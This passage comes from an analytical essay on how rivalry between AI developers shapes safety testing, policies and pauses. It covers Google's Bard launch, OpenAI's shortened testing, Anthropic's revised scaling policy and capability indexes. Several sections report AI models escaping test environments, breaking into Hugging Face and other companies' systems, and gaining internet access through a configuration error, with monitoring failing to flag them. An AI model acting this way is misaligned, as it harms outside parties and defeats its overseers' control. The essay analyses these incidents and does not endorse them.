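In this study, the closest equivalent to an AI developer with a comfortable lead is a browser with a dominant market share. Jo concludes that dominant browsers get slower patches, but the published estimates imply that this depends on the number of rivals. When there are four browsers in the market, one with at least 40% of users takes about twice as long to patch as the others. When there are seven, which is about average, it takes 4% less time than the others.

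Even this pattern is uncertain, because it appears with only one of Jo's two statistical methods. The other shows no significant effect of dominance. The two methods also give conflicting results on whether severe flaws get faster or slower patches.

Differences between companies affected patching times more than one extra rival did. After allowing for the type of flaw and the age of the software, Jo found that Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, each patched flaws more than 20 days faster than Microsoft. Patches also came about 50 days sooner when researchers made a flaw public within a set period. That figure probably exaggerates the effect of disclosure, because the programmes that collected the flaws also published them once a patch was out. A quick patch could therefore cause early disclosure as well as result from it.

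A later version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), uses data from 2009 to 2018 and again finds that browser makers patch faster in a more concentrated market, though the effect is weaker when one of them is too dominant.

The two lines of research may have reached different results because they count different rivals. Nandkumar and colleagues counted companies with the same flaw, whose customers can compare their responses directly. Jo counted every browser with more than 0.5% of the market, whether or not it had the flaw. Competition may speed up repairs mainly when rivals have to fix the same flaw.

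Neither study measures whether rivalry makes software worse at release. Over the ten years Jo studied, a US government database listed 1,148 vulnerabilities in Google's Chrome and 550 in Apple's Safari, but such counts also depend on how many people were looking for vulnerabilities.

How often a company releases software is also an ambiguous sign. Chrome began releasing a new version every four weeks in 2021 and added weekly security updates in 2023 (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*). In September 2026, Google moved to a new version every two weeks to deliver features and bug fixes faster (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Fresher features, faster fixes*). A shorter cycle leaves less time to test each version, but each version may contain fewer changes to test.

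### Selling a product or selling advertising

A company's business model can change whether competition encourages security. *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024) describes two companies that choose how much to spend on security, and hackers who prefer to attack the one with more customers. If a company fixes a share σ of its vulnerabilities, the number of successful attacks is proportional to its number of customers times (1 − σ)², because fixing more vulnerabilities means that fewer hackers try and fewer of those who try succeed. Raising σ from 50% to 80% therefore cuts successful attacks by 84% if the number of customers stays the same.

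When companies charge for their products, they spend less on security than would be best for society, and sometimes less than a monopolist would. A company that cuts its price attracts customers, but having more customers makes it a bigger target for attackers, which puts some people off. For example, a price cut might win 10% of the market if both companies' products were secure, but only 5% if both were easy to attack. Weak security therefore makes price cuts less effective and helps both companies keep prices high.

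When products are free and funded by advertising, companies have no prices to protect, so a company can use security to take users from its rival. Both may then spend more on security than a monopolist would, or even more than is best for society. This happens only if enough users consider security or each user brings in enough advertising revenue.

If attacks become more harmful to customers, companies that depend on advertising spend more on security, while the shortfall in security gets worse among companies that charge for their products. De Cornière and Taylor find that the best fine for a security breach exceeds the customers' loss when companies charge, but not when they rely on advertising.

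Their model suggests that a developer selling access to an AI model may have less reason to compete on security than one offering a free chatbot with advertisements, even if both face equally close rivals. It doesn't explain why Jo found slower patches with more competitors, since it compares a market of two companies with a market of one, and Jo's market had between four and eight.

### When a developer can repair an AI model

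Many AI developers host their models, running them on computers they control while customers use them over the internet. These developers can block a dangerous kind of request, replace the model or withdraw it, and the change reaches every customer at once.

Ordinary software often lacks this advantage because customers have to install patches themselves. Microsoft patched a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. August, Dao and Kim describe how, two months later, the WannaCry attack hit more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

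Hosting software for customers can make a company more or less careful before release. *Patching the Cloud*, a 2015 paper on hosted software, starts from the fact that a hosting company bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run the software themselves, which gives it a reason to test. But the hosting company can also repair defects faster, which gives it a reason to release early.

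Without a close rival, the company in the table loses 0.5 points from each bug. If hosting doubles the company's share of the damage, but faster repair cuts the damage from each bug by three-quarters, the company loses 0.25 points per bug instead and releases the program without any testing.

A developer can patch a hosted model without losing customers, but withdrawing it can send them to a competitor, especially one with an equally capable model. Close competition may therefore make a developer quicker to patch faults but slower to withdraw a model that it can't fix while keeping it on sale.

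Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can publish a safer version later, but it can't recall the copies people already have. The WannaCry victims would have benefited from installing the patch, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to replace it with a safer one. A developer can reduce this risk by hosting the model first and releasing the weights only after taking time to find and fix faults.

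Even a hosted AI model can cause harm that a later fix cannot undo. In Choi and colleagues' model, unsafe systems leave the market after one period, but withdrawing a system only prevents further harm. If a fault has a 1% chance each day of causing a disaster, fixing it in 10 days instead of 30 lowers the total risk from 26% to about 10%. But a fix on the tenth day cannot prevent harm from dangerous instructions that someone copied on the first.

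Patching is a poor substitute for testing when most of the harm is irreversible. In the table's example, suppose 1.5 of the 2 points of damage from each bug happen before a patch can help. The repair team is then no longer worth its cost, and the company tests for three months, or for two if it has a close rival. But if those 1.5 points fall on outsiders and the company doesn't have to pay for them, a close rival leads it to release the program immediately with all 80 bugs.

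## What AI companies did when rivals were close

Being able to fix problems quickly gives an AI company one more reason to release early when a rival is close. The record of what companies did in that position begins in late 2022. Part of it is documents the companies published, such as safety policies. Most of the rest comes from current and former employees, many of whom spoke to reporters anonymously. They saw decisions that outsiders could not, but they may be more critical than their colleagues, since satisfied employees have less reason to talk to reporters.

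### Google after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had pioneered much of the research behind it but had no comparable product on the market. Employees said this was partly because the company was wary of the technology's power and the ethical problems it raised. Their accounts appear in Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which draws on 18 current and former workers and internal documents.

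In December, Google's leaders declared a "code red". According to the employees, the leaders decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group reviewing new products that it might have to compromise so Google could release them faster. Google scores each product's readiness in several categories. Products still needed 100% for child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85%, rather than 99%, might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

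Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 (Fortune, 2023) and opened it to the public in March. One employee who tried it beforehand wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. Members of Gennai's team concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she overruled them. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

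This case is good evidence for the first prediction, that developers cut corners when a rival is close. We know when the rival made its move, and Google's leaders stated a lower standard within weeks. Google was also behind but close enough to catch up, the position in which weightlifters took the most risk.

But Google's review process was already weak before rivalry weakened it further. Google had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in a dispute that ended almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, and most ethics reviews of products were voluntary. Some employees thought Google had checked Bard enough and that it was safer than competing chatbots. A former product manager welcomed some of the changes that followed the code red, so part of what Google gave up may have been bureaucracy rather than safety.

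### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but only days for the newer o3. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

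One of those sources said testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A test lasting a few days would miss them unless newer methods work much faster.

Statements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, support part of this account. METR received an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before its release. It later described its evaluation of o3 as relatively short and said that more effort would probably have drawn better performance from the model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. If so, the test may have understated what o3 could do. METR was only one of the testers, so OpenAI may have spent longer than a week testing GPT-4.5.

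The *Financial Times* also reported problems with the quality of the tests. OpenAI had promised to test how much its models could help a determined person make a biological weapon after extra training in dangerous subjects, but it had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model, gives such a result for the older GPT-4o but none for newer models. A former technical employee criticized OpenAI for testing unfinished versions of its models. OpenAI said these were almost identical to the released versions.

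OpenAI's main defence was that it had automated much of its testing. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most severe risks, says the company also needs tests it can repeat frequently, because new methods let it improve its models more often and with less training. Under the policy, every new model that might be dangerous enough goes through automated tests. Human experts examine it more deeply if OpenAI's internal safety group asks for more evidence.

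This defence is more convincing for frequent small updates than for a big jump in capability. To fit six months of testing into one week, automation would have to make testers about 26 times as productive. If only a tenth of the tests need repeating for a minor update, testers need to be only 2.6 times as productive. OpenAI also acknowledges that its automated tests measure only approximate signs of a dangerous capability, and that it treats any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do.

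OpenAI had faced a similar complaint a year earlier. It sent out invitations to the 2024 launch party for GPT-4o before its safety team had run its tests, according to a person quoted by Windows Central. Setting a launch date before the test results are in makes it hard to act on a bad result. Nothing in that account links the date to a rival's actions.

### A clause about careless rivals

OpenAI published its revised framework on 15 April 2025, four days after the newspaper's report. One new clause covers cases where another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The clause applies to systems with a "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research. A system has High capability in biology and chemistry if it could help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat.

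If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has done this, it may reduce the safeguards it requires in the same area, on these conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. It does prevent two companies from undercutting each other in turn, since neither may go below the other's standard, but it still lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's.

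The first condition resembles an assumption in Tan's model, where holding back achieves nothing because a rival will create the same danger anyway. That may be true of one company's decision but not of several companies' decisions combined. If five developers relax their safeguards in turn, and each raises the total risk by 4%, which it considers too little to matter, together they raise it by about 22%.

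The clause depends on a rival's carelessness, regardless of how close the rival is. A developer a year behind could trigger it by releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, while a careful rival as capable as OpenAI could not. Because the clause only permits a future change, it is not evidence that OpenAI has weakened anything. Whether OpenAI will make such a change has become a more pressing question since it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a model called Astra.

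OpenAI did not link other changes in the revised framework to rivals. It removed mass manipulation from the risks the framework covers (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which requires at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new version better organized and better on the danger of models misbehaving inside the company. It also finds that the framework is not much of a commitment, because the framework generally leaves open how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

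### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI in promising restraint. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed it not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the stricter measures in the second group.

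Anthropic's main reason is that the total danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Slashdot quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

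Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition in its announcement. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had become dangerous enough to require stricter measures. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models appeared before such trials could finish. Anthropic also thought that politicians had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security standards alone.

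The new policy includes promises that depend on where competitors stand:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as long as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | To reduce risk at least as much as they do, and to delay until it can |
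| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could automate or greatly accelerate the work of large, leading research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power.

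None of these promises requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation where the racing models predict the most danger. Anthropic does separately promise to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Because it ties delay to a significant lead, Anthropic's policy is a version of the leader's rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

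The earlier promise was less firm than it appeared because a footnote had always contained an exception, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the think tank GovAI. At first the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended it to any developer that was passing one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic therefore had an exception for rivals' conduct six months before OpenAI added one.

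Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders nevertheless consider the change a broken promise. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything, and asked why any other developer should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. Williams and Freund also worry that others will use the change as an excuse, and think Anthropic should press harder for regulation if it believes that no company can solve the problem alone.

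Williams and Freund came to view the policy more favourably as they studied it. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and it began publishing reports on the total risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment that the company would not have followed.

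Anthropic says it had not yet faced a choice between pausing and falling behind. The change is therefore strong evidence of how the company expects competition to affect it, but it does not show that competition made any particular model less safe. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and the latest version listed on its policy page is 3.4, effective from July 2026.

### Competing for staff and customers

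The first version of Anthropic's policy also influenced other companies in a way that supports the more optimistic view of rivalry. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic. According to Anthropic, some developers have also adopted filters against biological weapons similar to those it introduced to meet its own policy.

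Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how it works through recruitment. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

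This could work even when customers can't judge how safe a model is. Experienced researchers can learn a good deal about a company's safety work from former colleagues, and losing those researchers would set back a developer in a close race. But Amodei has a stake in the theory and gives no figures. He also writes that the effect is stronger when the responsible company is in the lead, and admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

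There is less evidence that business customers reward safety. Amodei mentions only briefly that customers sometimes have a similar influence. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that some buyers consider models with downloadable weights both safer and cheaper. That puts pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, but by "safer" these buyers may mean control over their own data, which has little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

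Larger safety teams are not reliable evidence either. Google promised in 2021 to double the team that studied the ethics of AI. Two years later, current and former workers told Bloomberg that the team was demoralized and had little power, and that managers had told safety staff not to obstruct new products.

Outside testing grew in the autumn of 2026. Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with such evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged similar steps across the industry. Unlike a tester who receives a model a week before release, an embedded evaluator can see whether a test ended early or a manager ignored its result.

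Mills reports doubts about these groups' independence, because some have close ties to the companies and share investors and funders with them. Evaluators could also face the same pressure as New York's emissions inspectors if a developer could replace any evaluator that criticized it.

### Chinese developers and safety reports

Developers published a safety report with only 3.6%, or about 31, of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to an analysis cited in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Thorbecke uses the figure to describe the Chinese industry's past neglect of safety, though she does not state that every release was Chinese. The count treats minor updates and powerful new models alike, so it exaggerates how often a report was needed.

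Several Chinese companies became more careful in late 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests of severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed.

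Moonshot went further by reducing Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. This is safety effort in Dafoe's narrow sense because it probably made the product less useful to some legitimate customers, such as security researchers.

Close rivals were improving their safety at about the same time, which is consistent with the second prediction. But Thorbecke attributes the change partly to alarm about AI abroad and partly to pressure at home. Chinese officials had announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use, and in September the government added loss of human control to its list of AI risks. Companies that expect the same law may improve together even if they ignore one another.

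### Departures and disabled safeguards

Some employees left because they thought their company was being reckless. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a research scientist, left Google in February 2023 because it refused to deal openly with ethical problems. Jan Leike, who led research at OpenAI on making AI follow human intentions, left in 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders about safety. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year over safety concerns.

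In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10%. Days later, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) regards all of this as marketing, because warnings about AI's power also advertise it.

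People who resign over a concern give up their jobs, so their resignations are good evidence that the concern is sincere. But the resignations are weak evidence about the size of a company's lead, because Coxon and Hubinger were talking about the danger of AI itself, and an employee could hold the same view at a company with no close rival. A count of resignations would also be hard to interpret without knowing how many people the companies employed and how many left for ordinary reasons.

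Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said at a briefing in September 2026 that developers often run unreleased models without much safety testing and with safeguards missing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Earlier that year, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test, and its monitoring did not flag what the models were doing. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring used for public versions.

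Developers sometimes leave safeguards off to test a model rather than to save time. To find out what an attacker could do with it, a tester needs a version that rarely refuses, and OpenAI's framework includes this kind of testing. The failure is letting such a model reach other companies' computers, or not noticing when it does. Either haste or inexperience with a new kind of system could cause that. Neither company mentioned a rival in its explanation, as Gioino reports it.

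### Separating rivalry from other causes

The main changes look different when set beside the rival moves that might explain them:

| Change in safety effort | Rival's move | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Google considers lower fairness scores and releases Bard, December 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, November 2022 | Ethics reviews that were already weak |
| OpenAI gives testers days instead of months, reported April 2025 | Meta, Google and xAI compete, but no single release stands out | Automated tests and more frequent updates |
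| OpenAI adds its rival clause, April 2025 | None named | Safeguards achieve less if others offer the same capability without them |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Competitors in general move ahead | Unclear tests, politics, and measures no company can carry out alone |
| Chinese developers publish more tests, autumn 2026 | None named | A planned law and alarm abroad |

Google's is the only case in which a change closely followed a particular rival release. The other cases show companies changing course in a competitive market, which is much weaker evidence about the effect of the gap between them. OpenAI finished its six months of work on GPT-4 before Google opened Bard to the public. It gave testers only days with a model released two years later, when it had several strong competitors. This fits the first prediction, but nearly everything else about the company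 had changed too.

Growing capability complicates the comparison. A more powerful model should need more testing, so a cut in testing time is more worrying than it would be for an equally capable model. Improvements that look like a response to rivals may instead be a response to more dangerous models. Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological weapons in May 2025 under a policy that required them for more capable models, whatever its rivals did.

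Developers' finances and legal obligations also changed during these years. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of trillions of dollars, and Mills describes how this creates pressure to keep producing better models. Even a company with a comfortable lead would feel some of that pressure. California, New York and the European Union also began requiring developers to publish safety policies, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the new rules in California and Europe. Any increase in disclosure after these requirements began may therefore have little to do with competitors.

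The hardest problem is that nobody can observe the same company at the same moment both with and without a rival, but better records would allow some useful comparisons. For each model, a developer could record when testing began, when it planned to finish, how many hours people and automated systems spent on testing, which tests it dropped, and when it released the model. Researchers could then study models that were already in testing when a rival made a surprise release, much as Kao used the unpredictable dates of drug approvals. If the developer moved its planned finish date forward that week and left tests unfinished, automation would be an unlikely explanation for the shorter testing.

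A second comparison could be between a single company's products that have close rivals and those that don't. Suppose the company cuts testing from 12 weeks to three for a chatbot with several strong competitors, and from 12 weeks to eight for a specialized model with none. If automation shortens both tests by the same amount, it explains four of the nine weeks cut from the chatbot's testing, and rivalry could explain the other five.

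OpenAI could also check its claim about automation directly by running its current tests on the original GPT-4 and measuring how quickly they detect the dangers that took people two months to find. The shorter schedule is much less alarming if the tests detect those dangers within a few days, but if they miss them, OpenAI is saving time by learning less about its models.

Data on how long testing takes after a developer pulls ahead would also help. If automation made testing faster, it should stay faster even when competitive pressure eases. Evaluators embedded at the companies could collect most of the testing dates, but only if their agreements let them publish when a test was cut short and who decided to release the model anyway.

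## What AI companies do with a lead

One argument is that a leading developer can use its lead to work on safety. If it is six months ahead of its nearest rival and needs four months to make its next model safe, it can take the four months and still release first. It couldn't do that with a lead of only one month. Armstrong and colleagues express this argument mathematically, with a formula linking safety to the size of the lead.

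Anthropic applies the argument to itself by promising to delay a dangerous model if the company has a significant lead. IFP, a Washington think tank, applies it to the United States. It wants the government to extend the country's lead in AI so that the US has more time, and more leverage over other countries, to deal with the risks of AI that does AI research. To extend the lead, IFP proposes tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and protecting model weights from theft.

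Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* includes a list by Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, of what he would do if AI development were slower. He would learn much more about how models work internally, give outside auditors practice at inspecting companies, and investigate individual cases of bad AI behaviour in depth, among other things. Most of this takes months, so a lead of a few weeks would leave time for little of it.

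A leader can also use its lead to pull further ahead. Suppose a developer's best model doubles the speed of its research, while a rival six months behind has no such help. Over the next six months, the leader makes a year's worth of ordinary progress and the rival makes half a year's, so the lead grows from six months to 12. The bigger lead makes a pause safer for the leader, but the leader now gives up two months of ordinary progress for each month it pauses, instead of one.

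IFP also warns of this danger, although it wants the country to have a longer lead. If a leading company automates its research, the gap between the models it uses internally and those it sells could widen. This might give the company great economic power or an advantage in cyberattacks. IFP calls these risks speculative, and the evidence that leads grow in this way is mixed. Anthropic's own tests show faster progress with its Mythos models than with its earlier ones, but as of August 2026, independent tests by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, showed no recent speed-up.

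### Measuring the lead

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests of AI models into one scale. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on it, beating the previous high of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equaled about four months of progress. Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. If Anthropic had spent four more months testing Fable 5.2 before releasing it, OpenAI would have reached that level well before Anthropic did.

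Even the four-month estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154, with a likely range almost seven points wide, from 151.5 to 158.4. If the scores from November 2026 are equally uncertain, a five-point gap could be partly noise. *General capability and capabilities generally* compares the index to IQ, where the meaning of a point depends on the assumptions behind the scale. Converting points to months also depends on the pace of progress. At 20 points a year, the same gap would equal three months.

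Public scores also leave out models that companies have built but not released. Two companies with equal scores may be months apart if one has a much stronger model in testing. Outsiders can't easily check, because a company that thinks it is ahead has a reason to hide how it got there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

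The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best American models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the Chinese models as closing the gap. Comparing released models probably understates the gap, since the leading American companies have stronger models they haven't released.

The American lead over China is longer than the lead any one American company can count on. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic are level with each other and six months ahead of every Chinese developer. Neither can spend those six months on safety unless the other does too, because a company that waited alone would fall behind its American rival long before a Chinese developer caught up. IFP's plan to extend the national lead would therefore give the leading American companies time for safety work only if they slowed down together.

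### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic withheld the model from general release.

Anthropic was probably ahead at the time, but the size of its lead is hard to establish. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead of that trend. The figures come from Anthropic, as quoted in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post arguing that Mythos was a sudden acceleration. They compare Mythos with Anthropic's own past models, so Anthropic led by five months only if its best rival was still on Anthropic's old trend line. By July, OpenAI's models were breaking into other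 companies' computers on their own, which suggests that any lead in hacking had shrunk considerably within about three months.

Anthropic delayed sales of Mythos but continued to develop and sell other models. It later released Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that scored only one point above the old trend. This gave customers something new to buy, which made the delay less costly. A company can also use an unreleased model for its own research, so withholding a model from the public may protect people from misuse without reducing the company's lead.

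The delay has no clear end date either, partly because companies can widen access to such models gradually. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have released models to selected partners first. This gives security teams time to fix their software before attackers get the same tool, which is a good reason to delay whatever the size of the lead.

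Anthropic also had possible commercial and legal reasons for holding Mythos back. A company that sold a powerful hacking tool to everyone could face lawsuits and new regulation, and the announcement did prompt the Trump administration to take a larger role in releases. Keeping a model private also prevents rivals from training their own models on its answers, a practice that IFP wants the government to help companies stop. This motive is stronger for a company that is ahead, so a leader might withhold a model to protect its lead rather than to give up some of it for safety.

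### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI went further in August 2026 by pausing some of its training. Its models had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and on 7 August it said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, confirms that several kinds of work stopped:

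- Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restarted this work piece by piece as it improved security.
- It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.
- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller runs and tested its safeguards.
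- Many projects involving Astra remained paused until they met stricter security rules.

OpenAI gave up little of its competitive position by pausing training for two weeks. At a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, two weeks of progress is worth about half a point. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones, according to the Chinese business report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026). GPT-6 Astra later held the highest score on the index until Fable 5.2 passed it.

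The hold on the largest run may have been a larger sacrifice. Yang reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that OpenAI's executives gave no estimate of the delay, and that the company moved many researchers and a lot of computing power to alignment and monitoring. Monitoring also uses computing power continually, an amount OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. This is safety effort in Dafoe's narrow sense, because OpenAI could have used the same chips to develop or sell models.

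OpenAI had no clear lead when it announced its pause in August. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI was also behind in sales. Liu reports that its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and that investors were disappointed. OpenAI's decision to pause suggests that a company doesn't need a comfortable lead to show restraint.

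Several other reasons could explain the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safety policy required it to stop development when a model reached the critical threshold. Breaking that published promise would have been awkward for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Senator Bernie Sanders, who called the Hugging Face attack a clear violation of federal law, reminded OpenAI of the promise in a letter demanding a pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

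Some sceptics suspected that the delay was marketing, or an excuse for training that had gone badly. They had no evidence, but outsiders could not rule it out, because only OpenAI could see whether its new safeguards worked. The government doesn't seem to have ordered the delay. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plans to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

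OpenAI paused again after a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access, this time stopping training of its most capable models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 24 October that training had restarted. If the largest run from August was on hold until then, it was delayed by about nine weeks, or roughly two and a half points on the index. OpenAI may have had the best public score during the second pause, but the immediate cause was again a security failure. Even a company with no interest in slowing the race would have good reason to stop and repair its training system after such a failure.

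### Slowing alone or together

In July 2026, before OpenAI's first pause, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI research. They were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate pause.

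Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagreed that companies were trapped. He argued that the danger was already great enough for a company to stop on its own, and that its stopping would make it easier for others to stop. Irving acknowledged that his conclusion depends on the level of danger. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the signers when the risk is moderate and Irving when it is high enough.

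OpenAI's pause a few weeks later showed that a company could stop some work for two weeks without an agreement. Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). But Anthropic had just said it did not need to pause, so there is no sign that OpenAI's example made its closest rival stop. The signers' claim is more plausible for a pause of many months, because the company would lose far more.

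On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the Accord has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. Audits could still reduce risk by finding weak safeguards, but each company gains as much as before from getting ahead. Gan also estimates that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule, which suggests that voluntary promises to slow down would need every major developer to join.

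Companies may need legal protection to make such promises to each other, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The economist Samuel Hammond proposes a group of AI companies with a narrow exemption from that law. The group would share safety practices, pay for independent evaluations and enforce coordinated delays. He leaves the problem of China for later.

### What a pacing rule would limit

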